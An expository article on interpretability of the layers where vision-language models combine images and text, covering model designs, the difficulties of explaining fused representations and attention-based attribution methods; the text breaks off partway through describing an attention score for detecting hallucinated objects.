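# Interpretability of the fusion layers in vision-language models

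## Where images and text are combined in a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text or a score for how well they match. People use VLMs to caption photographs, search image collections, read documents and answer questions about pictures. Given a photograph of a street junction and the question "What colour is the traffic light?", a VLM should answer "red" if the light is red. The answer depends on both the question, which identifies the relevant object, and the photograph, which shows its colour, so the model must combine information from the two somewhere inside the network.

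A fusion layer is any layer in which a hidden state can come to depend on both the image and the text. A hidden state is the vector a model holds for one input position after a given layer.

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens in such layers. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) adopts a 2019 definition by Murdoch and colleagues, under which interpretability means extracting what a model has learned in order to explain how and why it produces its outputs. This covers two kinds of explanation. An explanation of an output identifies the parts of the input that the answer depended on, which for the traffic light might be the area around the lit lamp and the word "colour". An explanation of a mechanism identifies the components that carried the colour from the image to the answer, and the computation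 each performed. The first kind doesn't supply the second, because two models can depend on the same lamp pixels and still compute "red" differently. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between mechanistic work, which seeks a causal account of how components implement a behaviour, and correlational methods such as inspecting attention.

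### From pixels and words to vectors

A tokenizer splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding matrix supplies a vector for each one. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors too. The encoder is usually a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers that combine information from different patches. The output vector for the patch with the lit lamp can therefore also contain information about the pole, the housing and the sky.

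The exchange happens through attention. In self-attention every position i in a sequence produces a query vector q_i, a key vector k_i and a value vector c_i. The layer scores how strongly position i should read from position j:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d + M_ij

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and M is the mask, which equals 0 where position i may read from position j and minus infinity where it may not. A softmax function turns the scores for position i into weights A_ij that sum to one. A score of minus infinity gives a weight of zero, so the mask determines which positions can influence which. The layer takes the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j A_ij c_j, and uses it to update the vector at position i. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each position separately.

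Cross-attention is computed in the same way as self-attention, except that the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. For example, the queries may come from the text and the keys and values from the image. Language models that generate text normally use self-attention with a causal mask, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

### Two encoders compared at the end

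*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. An image encoder turns each image into a vector, and a text encoder does the same for each text. A linear map takes each vector into a shared space, where the model computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is highest when they point the same way. For a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairings and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. At the paper's batch size of 32,768, each training step includes more than a billion false pairings.

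CLIP has no fusion layer. Each encoder processes only its own input, and the similarity score is the first quantity that depends on both the image and the text. The model can rank "a red traffic light" above "a green traffic light" for the photograph, but it cannot generate a written answer to a question.

A model whose vectors are compared to produce a matching score can still combine images and text within its layers. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a newer model of this kind, which sends projected image features and word embeddings through one 24-layer transformer with bidirectional attention, so every position can use information from every other. If an input contains both a photograph and a sentence, all 24 layers can combine them.

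### Cross-attention layers inside a language model

*Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that can answer in free text, which CLIP-style models cannot do. It adds new cross-attention layers between the blocks of a pretrained language model whose weights are frozen. A separate module condenses the vision encoder's output into 64 vectors. In each new layer, the queries come from the text positions, and the keys and values come from those 64 vectors. The layer's output is multiplied by tanh(α), where α is learned and starts at zero. The model therefore starts out behaving exactly like the text-only original, and image information enters as training moves α away from zero. The smallest of the three Flamingo models has a new layer before every block, the middle one before every fourth, and the largest before every seventh.

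This model combines image and text in the cross-attention layers, where the image enters, and also in the frozen self-attention layers that come after the first of them. The first cross-attention layer writes image information into the hidden states of the words, so every later self-attention layer works on vectors that depend on both inputs and moves the mixed information from word to word. The text does not affect the 64 image vectors, which are the same for every question.

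### A projector in front of a language model

The commonest generative design, according to Lin and colleagues, connects a vision encoder to a language model through a bridge module. This module is the projector, a small network that maps the encoder's output into the language model's vector space. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, write the design out as follows. The vision encoder produces vectors v_1 to v_Tv, one for each of Tv image positions. The projector maps each of them separately:

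p_i = proj(v_i)

The results are the visual tokens, vectors that stand for patches of the image and that the language model processes alongside word tokens. If the question has Tt tokens with embeddings e_1 to e_Tt, the language model receives the joined sequence

[p_1, …, p_Tv, e_1, …, e_Tt]

and computes a hidden state for every position after every layer.

Projectors are simple. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA, put a single trainable matrix between CLIP's image encoder and a language model. The projector in *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) concatenates the features of four neighbouring patches and passes them through a two-layer network. Both projectors receive only image features, so they cannot fuse image and text. For example, they produce the same vectors for a lamp whether the question is about its colour or the number of pedestrians.

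One example is Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model whose internals later researchers have often studied. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) explains that the model resizes each image to 896 × 896 pixels and uses a frozen SigLIP encoder, trained with a variant of CLIP's objective. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) gives the remaining figures. The encoder divides the image into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Average pooling reduces the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 visual tokens, and a linear map converts each token to the language model's width of 2,560 numbers. The language model has 34 decoder layers. Each visual token covers 56 × 56 pixels, so a distant traffic light can fit inside a single token, averaged together with its surroundings.

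Attention in Gemma 3 is bidirectional within an image and causal elsewhere. Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, compares the image part to a jigsaw puzzle in which each piece connects with every other, and the text part to reading a book in order. Suppose the photograph comes first in the prompt and the question follows:

- Before layer 1, the hidden state at visual position i is p_i, which depends on the image alone.
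- In layer 1 that position can read only from other visual positions, because the mask gives every later word a weight of zero. Its new hidden state again depends on the image alone.
- The same step applies to layer 2, and so on up to layer 34.

The hidden states of all 256 visual tokens are therefore the same in every layer, whether the question after the image is "What colour is the traffic light?" or "How many people are crossing?" Text before the image, such as a system instruction or an earlier question, can still influence them.

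The model first combines the image and the question at the text positions. The word "colour" can attend to the visual tokens from layer 1, as can every later position, including the last one in the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. All 34 layers are fusion layers by the definition above. The attention mask determines only where fusion is possible, but the depth at which it occurs differs between models.

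Whether text can attend directly to an image also depends on the distance between them. In Gemma-3-4B, only layers 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 attend to the whole context. In the other layers, a text position can attend to at most 1,024 tokens. This window easily covers one photograph followed directly by a short question. If the question comes two thousand tokens later, it can attend directly to the photograph only in the five full-context layers, though information from the photograph can also reach it indirectly through the words in between.

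Gu and colleagues encountered the same asymmetry when they trained a small gate to delete visual tokens after the fifth layer. In Gemma 3, the gate has no access to a question that follows the image. With 80% of the visual tokens deleted, the model still scored 68.8 on ChartQA, a test of chart reading, and 75.1 on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs. Both scores were at least 90% of those with all tokens kept, so the gate could evidently choose useful image regions without the question. But Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each benchmark, so the gate could learn what chart questions generally need, and the result may not carry over to arbitrary questions about arbitrary photographs.

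In this design, attention layers trained only on text can move usable image information to the word positions. Krojer and colleagues paired three language models with three vision encoders and trained only the projector. A judge model rated the captions from these nine combinations at 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for a fully trained model, Qwen2-VL-7B. Captioning is an easier test than the traffic-light question, however, because the request is the same for every image and is not about one particular object.

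With a different attention mask, visual tokens can depend on the question. In *PaliGemma* (2024), the image and prompt tokens all attend to each other, and only the answer uses causal attention. The visual token for the lamp can therefore depend on the word "colour" from the first layer on. The same is true of T5Gemma 2, a relative of Gemma 3 that Gu and colleagues also studied, because its encoder processes the image and question together with bidirectional attention. Information found in a visual token may therefore concern the question in these two models, but not in Gemma 3 when the image comes first.

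### Training on both kinds of token from the start

LLaVA joins two existing networks, while other developers train one network on images and text from the beginning. *Gemma 4 Threw Out the Multimodal Encoders*, a personal blog post, traces this second approach to two earlier models, Fuyu-8B and Chameleon. Fuyu-8B, which Adept released in October 2023, projects image patches straight into the first layer. Meta's Chameleon, from May 2024, represents every input as discrete tokens in a single transformer.

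A model trained on images and text "from the start" can still have a separate vision encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) calls the whole Gemma 4 family "natively multimodal", yet four of its five sizes have a frozen vision encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters. The 12B model has none. It takes patches of 48 × 48 pixels, multiplies each by a single matrix with 35 million parameters, adds information about the patch's coordinates, and passes the result to a language model trained from scratch. The layers that process the question must therefore also recognise edges, colours and objects. Researchers can assign everything before the projector in LLaVA or Gemma 3 to vision, but Gemma 4 12B has no such boundary between modules. Its attention mask still determines which positions can attend to which.

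Lacking a visual encoder seems to hurt Gemma 4 12B only modestly. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) reports how much an image improves a model's prediction of text, measured in nats, a unit of information. The improvement was 0.53 to 0.76 nats for Gemma 4 12B, depending on the version, the prompt format and the number of image tokens, and 0.65 to 0.82 nats for models with encoders. With about 260 image tokens and the same prompt format, the improvement was 0.20 nats larger for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has an encoder, than for the 12B. Those two models also differ in size and internal structure, so the encoder may not account for the whole gap.

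### What open models use in 2026

Most recent open models with published designs still use an encoder followed by a language model. They differ mainly in the number of places where image vectors enter the language model.

| Model | Separate vision encoder | Where image vectors enter the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Yes (SigLIP-2) | Input, and again in the first three layers |
| Granite Vision 4.1 4B | Yes | Input, and seven further entries at deeper layers |
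| STEP3-VL-10B | Yes (Perception Encoder) | Input only |
| Gemma 4, four sizes | Yes (frozen) | Input only |
| Gemma 4 12B | No | Input only, from projected pixels |

Adding image features at more than one layer of the language model is called DeepStack. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a version that takes features from three levels of the vision encoder, projects them, and adds them to the hidden states at the visual positions in the first three language-model layers. The added features come from the image alone, so they give those positions no information about a question that comes later in the prompt. The benefit of DeepStack is disputed. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which it sped up training but did not meaningfully improve benchmark results, and the developers left it out.

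According to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), 18 of the 24 layers in the text stack of Qwen3.5-2B use linear attention, which replaces the pairwise weights A_ij with a running summary of earlier positions. Image information can still reach the question through that summary, but these layers don't give researchers a ready-made table of word-to-patch weights to inspect.

When image information enters a model at several points, a diagram of the model doesn't show which entry point determines the answer. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*. They gave a model two versions of the same photograph at once, with one object recoloured from red to blue at some entry points and unchanged at the others, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed when only the later entry points received the blue version,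 and 5% changed when only the input did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, changing only the input changed 65% to 74% of answers, while changing only the later entry points changed none. Two models built on the same plan could therefore give different answers to the same conflicting images.

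## Why combined representations are hard to explain

An attention mask shows where a model can combine an image with a question, but not what the combined hidden states contain. Seven difficulties make their contents hard to determine. Some arise from having two kinds of input: the answer can depend on a pairing of image and text, image vectors and text vectors lie in different regions, and image vectors have no names. Others affect every large neural network. For example, several concepts can share one direction, and there is no agreed correct explanation.

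### Answers that depend on a combination

Suppose a photograph shows a traffic light that is either red or green, and the question is either "Must I stop?" or "May I go?"

| Light | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Must I stop? | Yes |
| Red | May I go? | No |
| Green | Must I stop? | No |
| Green | May I go? | Yes |

The red light alone does not determine the answer, because it is yes to one question and no to the other. The same is true of the green light, and of either question without the photograph. If the four combinations of light and question are equally common, a guess based on one input is right only half the time, while the photograph and the question together determine the answer.

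This rules out a whole class of explanations. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, call a model multimodally additive if its score splits into one part for the text t and one for the image v:

f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)

A positive score means yes and a negative score means no. For the two "yes" rows to be correct, f(stop, red) + f(go, green) must be positive. For the two "no" rows to be correct, f(go, red) + f(stop, green) must be negative. In an additive model both sums equal f_T(stop) + f_T(go) + f_V(red) + f_V(green), so they cannot have opposite signs. Therefore, a model that scores the lights and the questions separately and adds the scores cannot reproduce the table.

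Hessel and Lee built a test on this idea. They score every pairing of the texts and images in a dataset, then construct the closest additive approximation to the model. For each pair, the approximation adds the text's average score over all images to the image's average score over all texts, then subtracts the overall average. In the traffic light example, where the scores are +1 and −1, all these averages are zero, so the approximation gives zero in every row. On a synthetic task that requires combining the two inputs, a neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8% under this approximation, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about photographs, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on a benchmark designed to require both inputs. Always giving the most common answer scored 23.4%, so LXMERT also used some information from each input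 separately.

Many tasks don't require interactions between image and text. Hessel and Lee also tested seven classification tasks on social media posts, and in many cases the additive approximation did about as well as the full model. A network with fusion layers may therefore make little use of them on a given dataset. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (Kim, Babiker and colleagues, 2026) points out that saliency maps, which colour pixels and words by importance, can look convincing even when the model effectively relies on one input.

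The image and the text interact in a VLM, so researchers cannot explain each one's contribution separately and then add them up. Words interact in text-only models too ("not" reverses the meaning of "safe").

### The number of possible interactions

Explaining a combined representation requires finding which combinations of tokens matter. Gemma-3-4B's 256 visual tokens and a 20-token question form 256 × 20 = 5,120 image–text pairs in each layer, or about 174,000 across all 34 layers. Pairs may not be enough, since a red lamp might matter only if it faces the driver and the question is about stopping. The 276 tokens have 2^276 subsets, roughly 10^83.

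To measure an interaction between two tokens, Kim and colleagues hide parts of the input and compare four scores:

Δ = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

They average this quantity over many choices of which other tokens stay visible. Even one choice per pair would require four runs of the model for each of 5,120 pairs, or 20,480 runs for one photograph and one question, so they measure only pairs of tokens that already rank as important.

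*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem in a version of CLIP that takes 196 image tokens and 30 text tokens. These form 25,425 pairs, of which 5,880 join an image token to a text token. The paper estimates the interactions from a random sample of masks. Its method can also keep only the 72 tokens with the largest individual scores, which leaves 2,556 pairs, but this could discard a token whose score is low because its effects in different combinations cancel out.

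Only a small fraction of the possible interactions may matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that important large combinations usually come with important smaller ones made from the same tokens, which makes the large ones easier to search for. About 200 terms approximated a model's output as faithfully as a much longer list did. The tests included CLIP, with 60 to 85 image patches and words per input. But CLIP has no fusion layer, and those inputs were less than a third as long as the Gemma example, so the result may not hold for a generative VLM.

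A text of 276 tokens has as many subsets as a combined image and text input of the same length. Fusion increases the number of subsets mainly because an image adds many tokens to a short question.

### Several concepts in one direction

A researcher who knows which tokens interact still has to interpret the resulting hidden states. Many neurons (single numbers in a layer's output) are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This limits the simplest approach, which is to examine one neuron at a time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation. A feature, such as "red" or "round", corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and a network can store more features than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap. They call this superposition.

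Their toy network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx,  y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When they were active most of the time, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

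Features interfere with each other when their directions are not perpendicular. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so one fully active feature also produces a reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour. If "red light" and "brake light" were neighbours, a weak reading for "red light" could come entirely from "brake light". The network can filter out such readings as long as few features are active at once.

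*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model with equally important features and separates three cases. If the network represents no more features than it has dimensions, their directions can all be perpendicular. If it represents more, some directions must overlap, whether the network represents all of the features or only some of them. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a large space can hold many features that overlap only slightly. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks.

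This argument also applies to models that don't process images, but fusion adds a complication because the same concept can have one direction for images and another for text. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Same Concept, Different Directions* with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned features. They trained one on image vectors and another on caption vectors from CLIP-style models, then looked for the feature that best marked each of 65 object categories. The mean cosine distance between the image and text directions for the same category was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees.

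Two separately trained autoencoders never agree perfectly, so some distance is expected. Lee and colleagues also compared pairs trained on the same kind of input, and the image–text distances were larger. A space that holds n concepts may thus need up to 2n directions. The models in this study have no fusion layers, so later layers of a generative VLM may still bring each concept's two directions together.

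Sparse autoencoders don't fully remove the ambiguity. According to *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026), a single feature learned from a VLM often still responds to several unrelated concepts.

### Image and text vectors in different regions

The separation also appears at a larger scale. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy completely separate regions of their shared space. They named this the modality gap and measured it as the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector. That difference had a length of 0.82, in a space where every vector has length 1.

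*Mind the Gap* traces the gap to the state of the encoders before training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two networks with different random weights produce two different cones. The gap appears even if both encoders receive identical data. CLIP's training objective then preserves it. Other papers give different explanations. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) removed the proposed causes in an idealised experiment, still found a gap after training, and concluded that the training objective itself creates it. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further candidates, including insufficient training and images that contain information missing from their captions.

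Liang and colleagues improved CLIP's performance on some tasks by widening the gap between its image and text embeddings, and other researchers found that narrowing the gap after training can make a model worse.

Image and text vectors also occupy mostly separate regions inside language models that process images. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) divided the hidden states of a layer into 8,192 neighbourhoods and counted a neighbourhood as mixed if neither images nor text made up 80% or more of its members. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0% of neighbourhoods were mixed at layer 8, 0.6% at layer 16 and 5.7% at layer 29. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the share was 5.7% at layer 9, 0.7% at layer 18 and 1.5% at layer 27. A layer with few mixed neighbourhoods can still fuse a lot of information, because the hidden state for the word "stop" can carry the colour of the lamp and still lie among other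 text vectors. But the separation means that a description learned from text may fail when researchers apply it to visual tokens in the same layer.

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, trace the modality gap in such models to how much processing the visual and text tokens have had before they enter. They use "modality gap" broadly, to cover the late and limited use of visual information as well as the geometric separation. Text tokens enter with what the researchers call lower semantic density, because only the visual tokens have already passed through an encoder. In PaliGemma-3B, the nearest neighbours of words such as "ocean" were spelling variants and then noise, while the nearest neighbours of an image patch showed related things. The researchers propose that the early layers build up the meaning of the text and that the model retrieves visual information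 only later.

Two experiments support the idea, though neither is decisive. In one, the researchers overwrote the hidden states in layers 15–17 of the 18-layer model with those from layers 2–4. The resulting change in the output, measured by KL divergence (zero for identical distributions), averaged 0.20 when they overwrote visual positions and 34.23 when they overwrote text positions. Much of that difference would arise even if the idea were wrong, because the model predicts its answer from a text position. Restoring an early state there erases most of the computation, while visual states so near the end have few layers left to affect the answer.

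The other experiment replaced eight visual tokens per image with the most similar text tokens, and the model attended more to those positions. Lower semantic density could explain this, but it could also be because the attention layers originally learned to respond to word vectors.

The pattern also varies between models. On average, text positions attended more to text tokens than to visual tokens in PaliGemma-3B, but more to visual tokens in Qwen2-VL-2B. Shanbhag and colleagues interpret the complete lack of attention from image to text in Qwen2-VL as a sign of poor integration, but a causal mask guarantees that result whenever the image comes first. Their explanation of how the gap arises is plausible but unproven, since they used 100 to 200 samples and did not retrain a model with denser text tokens, which would test it more directly.

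### Visual tokens have no names

*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) explains that a language model's text input is confined to a discrete set of vectors, while a visual token can lie anywhere in the embedding space. A researcher can look up the word "stop" in the embedding matrix, but the patch with the red lamp has no entry there. That patch may also include some of the lamp's surroundings, so no single word would describe it fully.

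Lin and colleagues describe interpreting visual embeddings in human terms as a challenge new to multimodal models. Visual tokens differ most from text at the input, where only text tokens match dictionary entries. After a few layers, the hidden state for "stop" has absorbed information from other tokens and no longer matches its entry, though researchers still know which word it started from. Visual tokens become somewhat easier to name with depth. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* found that the words closest to a visual token at the model's output layer were often relevant to its image patch.

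### Images are hard to edit cleanly

To find out what a hidden state does, researchers often compare two runs of a model on inputs that differ in one respect. This is easy with text, where replacing "red" with "green" changes only one token. An image has no equivalent unit. Turning a red traffic light green means darkening one lamp, lighting another in a different place, and perhaps changing a reflection on the road.

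Earlier researchers avoided the problem by adding random noise to the image vectors. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, showed that this can mislead. They used pairs of real photographs that differ in one labelled element, such as a puppy or a goat lying on grass, and copied hidden states from the model's run on one photograph into its run on the other. In BLIP, an older VLM with cross-attention, they identified the middle feed-forward layers as important using these pairs, but only the last one using noise. Their method is also imperfect, because the two photographs can have different backgrounds.

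Image-editing models now offer a closer match, but their edits need checking. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) make edits such as changing a red traffic light to green. They accept an image only if more than 10% of the pixels in the target region and fewer than 30% of those elsewhere have changed, so an accepted edit can still alter a good deal of the background. In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026), where each edit was meant to change one object or one attribute, 4,396 of 5,079 attempts succeeded.

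*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a much cleaner edit, mirroring the photograph. This works only for questions whose answer is "left" or "right", because mirroring does not change properties such as the color of a light. The difficulty of making clean edits comes from images rather than fusion, and also affects models that process only images.

### No answer key

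Even when a method produces an explanation of the traffic-light answer, there is usually nothing to check it against. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed 55 publications on explaining attention-based models, most of them multimodal, and found their evaluation largely unsystematic. The field has no unified definition of a valid explanation and no universally accepted metrics.

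The metrics used to evaluate explanations can be faulty. *DocXEval* (2026) uses 17 metrics to compare 13 explanation methods on models that read documents. Only a few methods did consistently well across the criteria, and two of the metrics, Monotonicity and Infidelity, proved unreliable.

Researchers can build test data for which they know the relevant inputs, as *LEMON* (2026) does. This shows which inputs a model should use, but a trained model may have learned a shortcut instead, in which case an accurate explanation would look wrong. Behavioural tests have a similar limit. Ding and colleagues treat a failed test as evidence against an explanation, but treat a pass only as a failure to find an inconsistency.

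A combined representation may not have a single correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that compute simple yes-or-no functions and are small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms matched the same network's internal states. The traffic-light table shows a function of this kind. One algorithm checks whether the light and the question match. Another checks for red with "stop" and green with "go", and answers yes if it finds either. Both give the correct answer in all four rows. This problem exists in any network, and the ones in the study processed no images.

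### Whether the tools are at fault

Much of the difficulty may come from the tools rather than the layers. The traffic-light rule is easy to understand, and only explanations that must take the form of a sum fail to capture it. A method that can report pairs could state it in one line.

Studies also show directly that the choice of method can change how interpretable a representation appears. LatentLens describes visual tokens by comparing them with words in full sentences. Using it, Krojer and colleagues judged 68% of the tokens interpretable, against 32% and 24% with two older methods. Kachko and colleagues suspect that methods which look for one direction per concept across the whole space miss structure that exists only locally. They tested whether an image of an object could retrieve a picture of its written name from the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-8B. In the deepest layer they examined,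 the correct match came first 14.9% of the time with the raw hidden states and 48.6% with the same states described by neighbourhood, so the raw states already contained information that the simpler comparison mostly missed.

This reply works best against superposition, the lack of names and the size of the search. It is weaker against the missing answer key, because a better tool can still return several explanations that fit equally well. The LatentLens result also concerns visual tokens, which under a causal mask contain no information from a question that follows them. The fact that these tokens are readable therefore doesn't show that the hidden states combining the lamp's colour with the word "stop" are readable too.

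## Attributing an answer to image regions and words

Attribution methods assign shares of an output to parts of the input. If a model answers "yes" to "Must I stop?", for example, a method might assign shares of that answer to the image patch with the lit lamp and to the word "stop". Some methods take the shares from the model's attention weights. Others remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes.

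### Attention maps and rollout

The simplest map uses attention weights that the model has already computed. Each attention layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. A researcher takes the weights from the position where the model predicts its answer, averages them over the heads, and lays those for the visual tokens over the photograph. For Gemma-3-4B, this gives one 16 × 16 grid per layer. VL-InterpreT, a 2022 tool that Kibria and colleagues cite, offers interactive visualisations for vision-language transformers.

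These weights become harder to interpret in deeper layers, where every position already contains information from others. For example, a high weight on a patch of sky could carry the lamp's colour to the answer if an earlier layer had moved the colour there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. A transformer layer adds the output of attention to the vector already at each position, so they represent layer l as an equal mixture of the two:

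B_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I

Here W_l is the layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads, and the identity matrix I represents what each position keeps. Multiplying the combined matrices across all layers sums the contributions of every path from an input token to the answer. Suppose the answer position gives "stop" a weight of 0.6 in layer 2, and "stop" gives the lamp a weight of 0.5 in layer 1. Both weights are halved when W_l is averaged with I, so that path contributes 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to the lamp's share.

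Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn to measure its effect on the prediction. Raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout. Rollout's advantage nearly disappeared in a pretrained sentiment classifier, where neither method's correlation with gradient-based importance scores exceeded 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema also warn that rollout favours early tokens in models with a causal mask. Since the image usually comes before the question, uncorrected rollout would tend to overstate the image's contribution in a model such as Gemma 3.

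### Weighting attention by its effect on the answer

Rollout treats every attention weight as support for the answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, instead weight attention by its effect on a particular answer. If y is the model's score for "yes", the gradient ∂y/∂A measures how much y would change if an attention weight increased slightly. They multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over heads:

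Ā = mean over heads of (∂y/∂A × A)⁺

The relevance matrix R starts as the identity matrix, because each token initially depends only on itself. Each self-attention layer then updates it:

R ← R + Ā R

After the last layer, the row for the answer position contains one relevance score for each visual token and word. Models with cross-attention also need matrices that track how the image and text influence each other. These start at zero because neither input has affected the other yet. A heavily attended patch of sky gets a low relevance score if changing its attention weight would barely affect the answer.

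Chefer and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 questions about photographs by removing image tokens in order of relevance. LXMERT's accuracy held up well after they removed more than 80% of the tokens, starting with the least relevant, but fell steeply when they started with the most relevant. The method outperformed raw attention and rollout on this test. But setting negative products to zero discards evidence against the answer. If a green arrow next to the red lamp made "yes" less likely, it might not appear on the map.

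These results come from models that predate today's generative VLMs. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a method for generative models. In its examples, Grad-CAM, an older gradient-based method, highlights many redundant regions. The new method suppresses most of them and filters out the remaining noise. The resulting maps are easier to read, but they can still highlight regions that the model did not rely on.

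### Whether attention maps match reliance on the image

Researchers can test an attention map directly by hiding parts of the image and comparing the effect on the answer with the map. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did this in *Attention Without Grounding* with models that answer questions about chest X-rays. One of these models, MedGemma-4B, represents an image as a 16 × 16 grid of tokens, as Gemma-3-4B does. The researchers covered each of the 256 patches with grey in turn and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. If the model relied most on the patches it attended to most, the rank correlation between attention and these effects would be close to 1.

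| Model | Correlation between attention and effect of hiding a patch |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, base | −0.098 |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 |

The positive result for LLaVA-RAD means little, because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Rollout and gradient-weighted attention did no better than raw attention on the MedGemma models. Their correlations with the absolute size of the effect ranged from −0.18 to −0.26.

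On a second set of X-rays, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. The results therefore suggest that attention is a weak indicator of which patches matter, rather than a reliable indicator of the wrong ones. Hiding one patch at a time can also understate the importance of a large structure such as the heart, because the neighbouring patches still show most of it.

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose models are more likely to answer correctly when their attention maps are more focused. Across 3,090 examples, the correlation between correctness and the number of separate regions in the map was 0.001. Yet masking the 30% of image patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma. A model can depend on the information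 in those patches and still get the wrong answer from it.

Masking a random 30% of an image would also do some damage, so only a comparison with random masking can show that the attended patches matter more than others. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) makes this comparison for a model with a visual grounder, a component that selects image regions. Accuracy on a visual benchmark fell from 83.8% to 77.7% with random masking, but to 36.5% when the masks covered the regions the grounder attended to most. Attention in some components can therefore identify the important regions, even though the averaged maps in the X-ray study did not.

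An accurate map may not line up with the object in the question, because the vision encoder has already mixed information from different patches. For example, the token for the pole might hold some of the information about the lamp's colour. *Where To Look?* (2026) measured the causal effect of individual image tokens in CLIP and six larger VLMs, and found that it correlated only weakly with the token's overlap with the target object. The model can also answer wrongly when the map lines up with the object. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which a model attends to the correct region but generates text that gives it the wrong attribute, as if it attended to the red lamp and answered "green".

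### An attention score for hallucinated objects

Attention may still help detect errors, even if it does not explain them well. *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to detect object hallucinations, in which a model mentions objects that are not in the image. According to *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), the team from Los Alamos National Laboratory presented the method at a computer vision conference in June 2026 as a monitor that can run while a model generates text.

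Suppose a model describes the junction as having "a traffic light, two cars and a bicycle", but there is no bicycle. The position for "bicycle" divides its attention between a start marker, the image, the instruction and the words already generated. The Prelim Attention Score (PAS) is the share that goes to the words already generated, averaged over the H heads of the model's first layer:

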